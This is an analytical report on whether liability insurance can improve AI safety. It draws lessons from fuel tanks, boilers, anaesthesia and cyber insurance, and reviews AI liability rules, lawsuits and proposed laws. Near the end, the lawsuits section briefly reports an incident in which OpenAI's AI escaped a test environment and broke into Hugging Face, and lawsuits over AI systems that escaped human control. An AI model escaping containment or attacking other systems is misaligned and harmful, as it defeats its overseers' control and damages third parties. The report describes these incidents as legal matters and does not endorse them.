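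Houses with certified Fortified roofs, which independent evaluators had inspected, did more than 50 percent better than houses whose roofs were built to a local code that matched the Fortified standard but were checked only by town officials. The researchers think the stricter inspections explain the gap. They may be right, but houses built to a local code matching the Gold level did about as well as certified Gold houses, which is hard to explain if inspection made the difference.

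### When the law makes firms prove they can pay

The tank study can't show whether the legal requirement helped, because all three states had it. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that such a requirement can work where fines and safety rules don't, because small firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt and regulators don't have the staff to inspect every site. Checking that a firm has insurance is much easier than checking that it maintains its tanks. The argument holds only if the insurer inspects in the regulator's place, or at least sets a price that makes inspection unnecessary.

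A better test comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to have a bond or similar backing for the cost of cleaning up their wells. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when the rule took effect. Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't choose to comply later.

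Many small drillers left the industry after the law. According to Boomhower's online appendix, the share of firms leaving in a year rose from about 10 percent to 16 percent. Among the smallest fifth of firms it reached 28 percent, while among the largest fifth it hardly changed. The number of unplugged wells that departing firms abandoned for others to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of state rules fell by about 23 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that small drillers broke water-protection rules less often after the law, but large drillers broke them about as often as before.

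This closely matches the theory of judgment-proof firms. The drillers who changed most had been able to avoid paying for damage, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better records. But the figures for violations compare the years before and after the law, so they are less convincing than those for exits, which use the staggered renewal dates. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from small drillers taking more care and how much from the worst ones leaving.

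A bond also differs from liability insurance in that the company that issues it can usually demand its money back from the driller after paying a claim, so the driller has less reason to become careless. An insurer normally can't do this to its own customer. The Texas result is therefore better evidence for making firms prove they can pay than for making them buy insurance. Compulsory car insurance did not clearly reduce deaths, which suggests the two requirements can have different effects.

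Firms may also find ways around such rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after changing hands. An AI company could try something similar by putting its riskiest system in a subsidiary with few assets. A requirement would have to apply to whoever ran the system and be set at a level that reflected the harm the system could do.

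### How far AI deployments resemble these cases

Fuel tanks were unusually well suited to insurance. Tens of thousands of sites were similar, and enough of them leaked each year for insurers to learn which kinds of tank were dangerous. An insurer could find a tank's age and construction in its records, and engineers already knew that old steel rusts. The owner could lower the premium by replacing the tank. Alabama's roofs share most of these features, although hurricane damage is less regular than rust.

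A customer-service chatbot comes fairly close, because it makes mistakes often and its insurer can easily check some precautions, such as a cap on refunds. Driverless cars are probably a better match, because people notice crashes and insurers already know how to value them. In both cases an insurer could lower the premium for customers who take a specific precaution and later see whether claims fell.

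Most AI deployments are harder to govern through insurance than tanks are. A chatbot may make frequent mistakes without producing many claims, and the best precautions, such as careful testing, are difficult to verify from outside. A tank's double wall is still there ten years later, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, which can make last year's claims a poor guide to next year's. Tanks also rust independently of one another, while a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies in the same week. A premium based on each company's own record would not reflect that risk until the losses had already happened.

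The evidence is weakest for the accidents that worry people most. The tank study gives some support to Trout's view that insurance does the most good for catastrophes that harm strangers, because leaks harmed neighbours and many station owners couldn't have paid for the damage. But an average leak cost $125,000, and insurers had thousands of leaks to learn from. Nobody can run the same comparison for a disaster that has never happened, so the case for insuring against one must rest on theory and on what insurers have done about other rare disasters.

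Better evidence is possible for ordinary deployments. A state that required insurance for AI agents could copy Texas and assign each company a different starting month. Researchers could then compare companies that already had cover with similar ones still waiting for it, provided that both groups had to report their accidents.

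## Learning from cases where insurers did and did not improve safety

Most insurers' efforts to make technologies safer had no comparison group like the one in the Michigan fuel tank study, so anyone judging whether insurers caused an improvement has to look at what they did, when accidents fell and what else was changing. People who think insurers can regulate usually cite boilers, electrical goods, fire protection and anaesthesia. Sceptics cite insurance for company directors and insurance against hacking, which is the closest comparison with AI.

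### Steam boilers

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, the year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat Sultana and killed more than 1,100 people. It sold insurance together with inspections, in which its engineers examined a factory's boiler and told the owner what to repair. The company could cancel the insurance if the owner refused. Much of the premium paid for the inspections, which made commercial sense because one explosion could flatten a factory and an inspector could often find the weak plate beforehand.

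Congress had required inspections of passenger steamboats since 1838, but few owners of factory boilers faced a similar rule. Private inspection alone did not end the explosions. In 1905, almost forty years after Hartford opened, a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 58 people. In 1907, Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules. With help from Hartford's engineers, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national model code in 1915, and states and cities gradually made it law.

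Boiler explosions became rare over the following decades, but it is hard to say how much the insurer contributed. Steel replaced iron, and many factories stopped running their own steam engines once they could buy electricity. Owners who paid for inspections before the law required them were probably already more careful than other owners.

The later legal arrangement may matter more for AI than Hartford's early record. Many states let insurers' inspectors carry out legally required inspections once the state has commissioned them. The insurer supplies the expertise, and owners without insurance must still have their equipment inspected.

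### Electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the testing body that property insurers founded in 1894, wrote safety standards for electrical goods and let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed its tests. Insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect the mark, although no general law required it.

Some of these standards later became binding through the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, another body that insurers formed, publishes this model code for states and towns to adopt. The code accepts certain products only if an approved laboratory such as UL has certified them.

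Trout and colleagues give a modern example. In 1995 UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects the kind of sparking that starts fires. UL introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the code required the device in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

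That is a fall of about 27 percent, and the device can explain only part of it. The 1999 code required it only for bedroom circuits in new homes, and most Americans live in older homes. House fires of all kinds also became less common over the period. Insurers no longer funded UL by then, so the example is better evidence for independent testing than for insurance.

UL took about four years to get from an investigation to a rule in the code. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Trout and colleagues accept that standards for AI agents would have to change much faster than electrical ones.

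### Ratings for towns and cars

Insurers also grade whole communities. The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a 1915 schedule, gives a town up to 105.5 points for its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to score how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Property insurers use the scores when setting premiums, so a town that improves its water mains can lower its residents' premiums. No single homeowner would pay for the mains, and an insurer with only a few customers in the town would gain little from paying for them.

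Local law makes the building codes binding. Federal law also helps, as Trout points out, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of antitrust law, which makes it easier for competitors to share loss data and use a common schedule.

Trout and colleagues say that insurers give these discounts because the schedules work. They cite a National Institute of Building Sciences estimate that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. But that estimate covers the effect of the codes, not how many towns adopted a code or hired another inspector to improve their score. The study of Alabama's storm-resistant roofs likewise tested the roofs and not the discounts.

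Crash ratings are linked more directly to what manufacturers do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, publishes ratings that car buyers can compare. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. They attribute much of the fall to design changes that the ratings prompted. Federal standards for roof strength also rose towards the end of that period, so the ratings don't account for all of the fall. Trout and colleagues think the ratings and standards worked together, since better designs made it easier for regulators to raise the legal minimum.

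### Anaesthesia

In the mid-1980s, after years of rising malpractice premiums, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers began the Closed Claims Project. Anesthesiologists read insurers' files on finished cases, recorded what had gone wrong on a standard form, and published the patterns they found. One hospital might see a particular kind of fatal mistake once in ten years, but the pooled files contained many examples. Because the cases were over, lawyers on both sides had little reason to keep the reviewers out.

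Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for anaesthetists who adopted the recommended practices. They also report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that experts widely consider the project and other insurers' work a major cause.

The size of the fall depends on how researchers count deaths. Trout and colleagues take these rates from Li, Warner and colleagues (2009), who used death certificates, which can miss an anaesthesia death if the doctor doesn't mention the anaesthetic. *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (Lagasse, 2002) reviewed deaths in two hospital networks during the 1990s and found a rate of about 1 in 13,000. If that rate is typical, anaesthesia became safer by much less than a factor of ten.

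The timing also makes it hard to give the project most of the credit. The society adopted national standards for monitoring patients in 1986, before the project had published much. Harvard's teaching hospitals had already written similar rules, after the insurer they jointly owned found that anaesthesia claims were costing it a disproportionate amount. Devices that measure blood oxygen were spreading at the same time. Insurers' claims data therefore helped start the change in Boston, and the national project probably did more to confirm and spread the change than to start it.

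Claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent of all anaesthesia claims in the 1970s to 32 percent in the 1990s. That share could have fallen only because patients sued more often over minor injuries. But premiums also fell, even though the average payment on a successful claim rose, which suggests that successful claims became less common.

Ordinary malpractice law made insurers pay for doctors' mistakes, so insurers had files on those mistakes and a reason to study them. The project depended on insurers being willing to share these files, but it didn't need a special statute.

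### Directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. Insurers have a financial reason to restrain bad management, because they lose money when managers mislead investors, and they see the inside of many companies. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout this market for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and found that insurers did not monitor companies during the policy and did little to control legal costs after a lawsuit began. Underwriters did ask about a company's culture and its managers' character before setting a price, but a premium is a small cost to a large company.

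Baker and Griffith trace the problem to who buys the policy. Managers choose the policy and shareholders pay for it, but an active insurer would mostly restrain the managers. If an insurer demanded changes, the managers would probably look for another insurer.

The law gives managers a lot of protection from personal liability. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company insure its directors even against liabilities that the company itself could not legally reimburse. Policies exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, and most shareholder lawsuits settle before then.

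These interviews show that insurers did little monitoring, but not whether insured companies committed more fraud than they would have without cover. Still, the reason for the lack of monitoring could apply to AI. A start-up that buys AI cover because a big customer demands proof of it may have no interest in being inspected.

### Cyber insurance before ransomware

Cyber insurance grew out of a disclosure law. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue, and insurers began to cover the lawsuits. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

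Officials hoped the new market would also make computers safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a roundtable that the Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 to find out what was slowing the market's growth. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

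Insurers never collected enough data to do this. State laws required companies to report stolen personal data but not most other attacks, so companies often did not disclose ransomware and espionage. Insurers had their own claims files but mostly did not share them, even though antitrust law allowed some sharing. Major insurers did not set up a joint data service, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Even good data would have become outdated quickly, because attackers change their methods when defences improve.

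Insurers relied on questionnaires that could miss a critical weakness. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication when it had forgotten to turn it on for a few old accounts. An insurer could have paid for a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. But a test takes time and money, and a competitor might offer the same customer a policy based on a questionnaire alone.

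The lawyers who discouraged record-keeping after a breach often also oversaw the technical investigation, partly because American law can protect documents prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure. Trout concedes that these lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing findings even with the company that was attacked.

Trout cites workers' compensation, under which American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, as precedent for the remedy of stricter liability. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. The Depression, the war and new machinery also changed factory work in those years, so insurers can't be credited with the whole improvement.

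### Ransomware and the tighter rules after 2020

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers did not expect the sharp rise in claims for these attacks in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurance may also have made the crime more profitable, since an insured company can more easily pay a ransom. This is a form of moral hazard that affects the criminal as well as the customer, and Trout and colleagues list it as a reason for scholars' doubts about cyber insurance.

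Insurers then became stricter and settled on minimum safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Some began to scan customers' systems throughout the year and warn them about weaknesses. They also worked with cloud providers, which could already see many customers' security settings. Trout and colleagues say insurers now routinely offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, but Schwarcz and Wolff maintain that most premiums still depend on revenue and industry.

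The safeguards existed before the surge, but an insurer that insisted on multi-factor authentication risked losing business to one that didn't. Trout and colleagues think the surge would have been smaller if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum standards earlier. That seems likely, since attackers often get in with stolen passwords, but Trout and colleagues don't estimate how many attacks the standards would have stopped.

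Recent cyber insurance claims look better. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that Allianz received around 300 claims in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, but claims above €1 million fell by about 30 percent and the overall severity of claims fell by more than half. Early detection can greatly reduce losses. In Allianz's example, a manufacturer with 2,000 employees would lose about €20,000 if it caught an intruder early, and about €20 million if the intruder took over its network and encrypted everything.

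Allianz gives much of the credit to its customers' spending on security, some of which insurers had required. But six months is a short record, and the company also credits the police, who disrupted two leading ransomware groups in early 2024.

Some of the harm may have moved to other companies. Allianz's head of cyber claims says that attackers are turning to companies with weaker protection, and that the specialists who respond to attacks are mostly busy with "uninsured and smaller companies". If attackers switch from insured companies to uninsured ones, insurers' claims fall, but the total harm may not.

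### Why AI insurance might repeat the cyber record

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to fail to improve safety for much the same reasons. If the law makes companies pay for more of the harm their AI systems cause, those companies will buy insurance, and insurers will influence which safeguards they adopt. To choose safeguards well, insurers need records of past failures, which companies have strong reasons to hide. In some cases, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses an AI model to find a flaw in a company's software and write a program that exploits it.

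Insurers would also have to judge systems that their customers don't fully understand. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, only 20 percent of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. If experts don't agree on what makes a system safe, an insurer can't easily decide which safeguards deserve a discount.

AI could be harder for insurers than cyber risk in one respect. Separate policies now cover most cyber risk, so an insurer can build a team that sees all its cyber claims. AI losses are spread across general liability, professional and cyber policies, so insurers have fewer chances to develop expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for driverless cars and for the narrow guarantees of a particular AI system's performance that a few insurers have sold for years.

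Trout agrees that cyber insurers made serious mistakes but thinks AI insurers can avoid them. Instead of waiting for claims, AI insurers can cheaply test a live system by red-teaming it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Trout and colleagues add that AI failure data is safer to share than data on cyber incidents. For example, publishing how often a chatbot invents facts doesn't help hackers or reveal personal details. And because the technology changes so fast, an insurer gains little by keeping its data secret.

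The argument from testing is not very reassuring, because cyber insurers could test their customers too. Trout and colleagues themselves describe red-teaming as virtually identical to penetration testing, yet most cyber insurers sent a questionnaire instead. As for secrecy, insurers have less reason to hoard data if it loses its value within months, but they also have less reason to pay for a shared database.

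A better reason for optimism, which Schwarcz and Wolff partly accept, is that many AI failures are accidents. Suppose an insurer tests a customer-service agent and finds that it miscalculates one refund in 500. That result should stay roughly right until somebody changes the agent or the work it does, but a test of a company's defences against hackers can become outdated as soon as hackers try something new. This advantage is smaller for an agent whose developer updates it every few weeks, and it disappears when someone deliberately attacks the agent.

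### Less harm or better customers

Trout and colleagues also argue that the best cyber insurers already prevent losses. Their main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of an insurer's premiums that it spends on claims and legal defence. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States, the quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29 percent from 2018 to 2024. The gap between them and the quarter with the highest ratios widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They conclude that the best insurers had fewer and smaller claims because they chose customers carefully, required safeguards and gave security advice.

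A low loss ratio can have other causes. Suppose an insurer collects $10 million in premiums and pays $6 million in claims, a ratio of 60 percent. The table shows four ways it could halve that ratio. (The figures are invented, and assume that the remaining customers stay.)

| What the insurer does | Premiums ($m) | Claims ($m) | Loss ratio | Direct effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its prices | 20 | 6 | 30% | None |
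| Drops the fifth of its customers who cause 60% of claims | 8 | 2.4 | 30% | None |
| Excludes half of the losses it used to cover | 10 | 3 | 30% | None |
| Gets customers to adopt safeguards that halve their losses | 10 | 3 | 30% | Falls by $3m |

Only the last of these makes anyone safer directly. Dropping bad customers could reduce harm indirectly if those customers then improved their security to get cover again. But they might instead find a less demanding insurer or go uninsured.

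Luck also affects loss ratios. Trout and colleagues group the insurers by loss ratio, so the best quarter would look good even if chance alone had decided which insurers received the big claims. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers stayed in the best group year after year and had stricter requirements than the others. Trout and colleagues name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that combine low loss ratios with extensive security services. Those services may reduce losses, but they may also attract companies that already take security seriously.

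The gap may have been wider in 2020 because claims rose relative to premiums at every insurer. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40 percent while premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74 points without any insurer becoming better than its competitors at preventing losses.

The second piece of evidence comes from Germany, where losses among companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70 percent over four years while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250 percent. Trout and colleagues describe this as a survey of German businesses, but their source, Allianz Commercial, calls the 70 percent number "insurance industry figures". Insured losses grew to about 1.7 times their starting level and the economic impact to 3.5 times, so the ratio of insured losses to economic impact roughly halved.

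The two figures behind this large difference may not measure the same things. The economic impact of cybercrime can include losses that a policy doesn't cover, such as the value of stolen designs. Insured losses can also grow more slowly because insurers lower their limits or add exclusions. And the comparison doesn't show how the number of insured companies changed. If that number doubled while their total losses rose by 70 percent, the average loss per company fell by 15 percent.

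Allianz credits insurers' requirements and advice for the gap, but its head of cyber insurance for North America also says that companies that buy cover "tend to be risk aware" and more willing to invest in security. The German figures can't show how much each factor contributed, or how many attacks moved from insured companies to uninsured ones.

Researchers could compare insured companies whose policies renew on different dates, as in the Texas drilling study. Because all of these companies would have chosen to buy insurance, the comparison could separate the effect of insurers' demands from differences between companies that buy insurance and those that don't. Researchers would need incident reports even from companies that refused the new terms and left, and they would have to check whether attackers had moved on to uninsured companies.

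Even if cyber insurance greatly improved security at insured companies, it might do little for the economy as a whole. The companies that most need better security may be the ones without insurance. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers 1 to 10 percent of cyber losses. Among businesses that have cyber insurance, it pays for 28 percent of the cost of an average breach.

Since 2020, cyber insurers have made many customers adopt a few well-understood safeguards, and some of those customers are probably safer as a result. But the loss ratios and the German figures don't establish that insurance has reduced the total harm from cybercrime.

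An insurance market can grow even if insurers don't improve safety. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call worries about whether AI liability can be insured exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect AI cover to develop as cyber cover did. They describe cyber insurance as a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone, although Trout and colleagues give about $16 billion for the whole world. This growth is consistent with Abraham's doubts about insurers as regulators, because an insurer can profit by charging its customers enough as a group, even if it can't tell which of them are careful. CSIS observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' safeguards.

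## Settling who is liable for harm done by AI

AI liability insurance, like cyber insurance, depends on lawsuits. If the law doesn't hold a deployer liable for an accident, its insurer has no reason to reward safety testing. Forcing the deployer to buy insurance would not help, because premiums would then stop tracking the risk, as the law professor Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold warned in their 2025 comments on California's draft report on frontier AI.

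Unclear liability causes a different problem, because one court ruling can raise the cost of every policy at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 chatbot policies, and each customer has a 1 percent chance a year of a lawsuit over a $1 million injury. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other examples below.) If victims win one suit in ten, claims average $1 million a year, or $1,000 per policy. If a court then rules that chatbots count as products, and victims start winning half their suits, claims average $5,000 per policy. Insurers normally cope with uncertainty by selling more policies, so that good luck with some customers offsets bad luck with others, but that doesn't work when the same ruling affects every policy. The ruling usually applies to past injuries too, so it can also raise the cost of policies already sold.

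### One accident under three rules

A landlord uses an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests. A software company built the agent on a general-purpose model from a large developer. A tenant writes that the hallway smells of rotten eggs, and the agent files the message as a cleaning request. The smell comes from a gas leak. The gas explodes and injures a neighbour, whose losses total $900,000.

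Under negligence, a company pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The neighbour could argue that a careful landlord would have had a person read urgent messages. A case against the developer would be harder, because the neighbour would need to know how the developer trained and tested the model. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. So the neighbour probably wouldn't win by arguing that the landlord shouldn't have used an agent at all.

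Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product. The defect can be a flaw in the design, an error in manufacturing a particular item, or a missing warning. The neighbour must show that the agent is a product and that it was defective, for instance because a simple rule could have sent every message about a smell to a person. Proof that someone was careless isn't necessary, although many states' tests for a defective design come close to requiring it.

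Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a company pays even if it was careful and its product had no defect. Courts apply this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Using AI to sort repair requests is not nearly dangerous enough to qualify, so a legislature would have to extend the rule to cover it and choose who pays.

| Rule | What the neighbour must prove | Landlord (deployer) | Software company | Model developer |
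|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | Most likely to pay | May pay | Less likely to pay |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused the injury | Sold nothing, so usually does not pay | Most likely to pay | Usually pays only if the model itself was defective |
| Strict liability | That the activity caused the injury | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |

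The liability rule also determines which insurer has a reason to act. The landlord's insurer could require that a person check urgent messages in that landlord's buildings, while the software company's insurer could press for a safer design that would protect the tenants of every landlord using the agent.

### Contracts that move the cost

The three companies can agree among themselves who bears the cost. The developer's terms may include a disclaimer, which denies responsibility for errors, or an indemnity, which requires the software company to pay the developer's legal bills. The neighbour signed neither contract, so the contracts cannot reduce what the companies owe the neighbour. Weil and Arnold would therefore let companies divide liability by contract largely as they choose, except for harm to third parties.

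Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the neighbour $900,000, and the software company has promised to indemnify the developer. The software company has $200,000 in assets and a policy that covers indemnities up to $500,000. The developer recovers $700,000 and bears the other $200,000. The software company's insurer has paid for a fault in a model that neither the insurer nor the software company could inspect.

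*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, argues that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the model. Since 2023, however, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered to cover certain business customers against copyright claims. An underwriter therefore has to read an applicant's contracts as well as examine its AI system.

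### What courts have decided so far

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answers, and the tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims ruling. Because Moffatt sued only the airline, the tribunal had no reason to consider whether the chatbot's builder should share the cost.

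The wrongful-death suits could do more to establish who is liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a chatbot and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

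A larger group of cases is now before one judge in San Francisco, Ethan Schulman. The court began coordinating twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, most of them alleging product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families say ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. Schulman has approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, but the parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product, and his ruling on that question could affect all 33 suits.

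Other plaintiffs rely on different rules. A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a person who used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* treats this as a professional services case because Nippon accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. Insurers usually cover defective products and professional mistakes under separate policies, so the classification of a claim can affect which insurer pays, or whether any does.

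State governments have also sued. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Eight more states sued in October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making false claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. Each court could reach a different answer. Saunders-Medina (2025), in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a RAND panel whose participants warned that such variation would leave developers and deployers uncertain.

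California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state says the company's practices endanger the public and so amount to a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the state also seeks civil penalties and accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is at its earliest stage, and the court has not ruled on the state's claims.

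Even a complete victory for California might cost insurers little, because state law forbids them to pay penalties or restitution in an unfair-competition case brought by the attorney general. The suit could still change OpenAI's behavior directly, and a finding of public nuisance would probably encourage victims of similar incidents to sue for damages, which insurers can cover. Days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over AI systems that escaped human control. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages, so insurers would again pay little beyond any legal fees they had agreed to cover.

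### What the proposed laws would make insurable

The AI LEAD Act, which US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over whether AI is a product by defining AI systems as products. Victims could sue developers under federal law for defective designs or missing warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Insurers could then price developers' cover under one national rule and learn from a steady flow of ordinary injury claims.

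The European Union has already chosen this approach. Its revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. When a case is technically very difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, which leaves the company to prove otherwise. The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. They also let a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, unless a member country chooses otherwise. That defence could matter a lot for AI models, whose developers often discover new behavior after release.

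Some American state bills would set damages for each violation. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) describes a Minnesota proposal to let people sue for up to $1,000 if a business doesn't tell them they are talking to AI. An airline that failed to tell 2,000 customers could owe $2 million even if none of them lost money. An insurer can price this risk easily because it can check whether the chatbot displays the notice.

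Two proposals would set opposite liability rules for similar catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026 that would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would shield frontier developers from liability for some disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The shield would cover attacks with weapons of mass destruction and acts by an unsupervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

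The Illinois bill would remove most of a developer's reason to insure against these disasters. Developers would still be liable for reckless or intentional harm, but insurers generally refuse to cover intentional harm. Weil and Arnold warned in 2025 that liability shields based on light duties such as transparency would leave companies with much less reason to do anything the law didn't expressly require. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In April 2026 the bill was in committee, and its sponsor said sweeping relief for developers was "highly unlikely" to survive in the final version.

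The model bill would create a large liability to insure, but its threshold would make claims hard to price. Harm can meet the threshold in a single event or cumulatively over any 12-month period. If an AI model contributed to 40 deaths in the spring, an insurer might not know whether strict liability applied to those deaths until the total reached 100.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). If the final text does not limit liability to catastrophes, it would produce small claims as well as large ones, and insurers could use those claims to set prices. Insurers would also need the text to define "unintended", since someone may have asked for a result without intending how the model achieved it.

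### Whether strict liability is worth its cost

Weil argues that courts should treat building frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Under negligence, a developer can avoid liability by following best practice, but nobody yet knows how to make these models safe, so best practice may not be good enough. Under strict liability, a developer would have to weigh the danger that remained after every known precaution, and might decide to wait.

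Ordinary liability doesn't work for a disaster too large for the developer and its insurers to pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose one such incident in 1,000 becomes a disaster costing $1 trillion. Punitive damages of $1 billion for each near miss would make the developer pay for that risk in advance. If one incident in ten became a disaster, the damages for each near miss would have to be about $100 billion, which few developers could pay. Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are rare, and would then consider requiring government approval before a model's release.

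Punitive damages would also do little to make insurers prevent harm. California, New York and some other states don't let insurers pay them, so the developer, but not its insurer, would have a strong reason to avoid near misses. The amounts might be unconstitutional too. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's actual loss will rarely be acceptable, although courts may consider the harm that could have happened.

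In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld argues against broad strict liability because it would make many people pay twice for insurance against injury. They already have health insurance that pays for their injuries, and he expects companies to pass on the cost of their liability insurance in higher prices.

An AI product might cause injuries costing $10 per user each year, all of which health insurers pay. If strict liability prevents $2 of this, the seller's insurer owes users the other $8. If lawyers and administration cost another $8, the price of the product rises by $16. Users get $8 back as compensation for bills their health insurers have already paid, so they have spent the other $8 on overheads to avoid $2 of injuries. Health insurers can sometimes claim the compensation for themselves, which reduces the duplication but not the legal costs.

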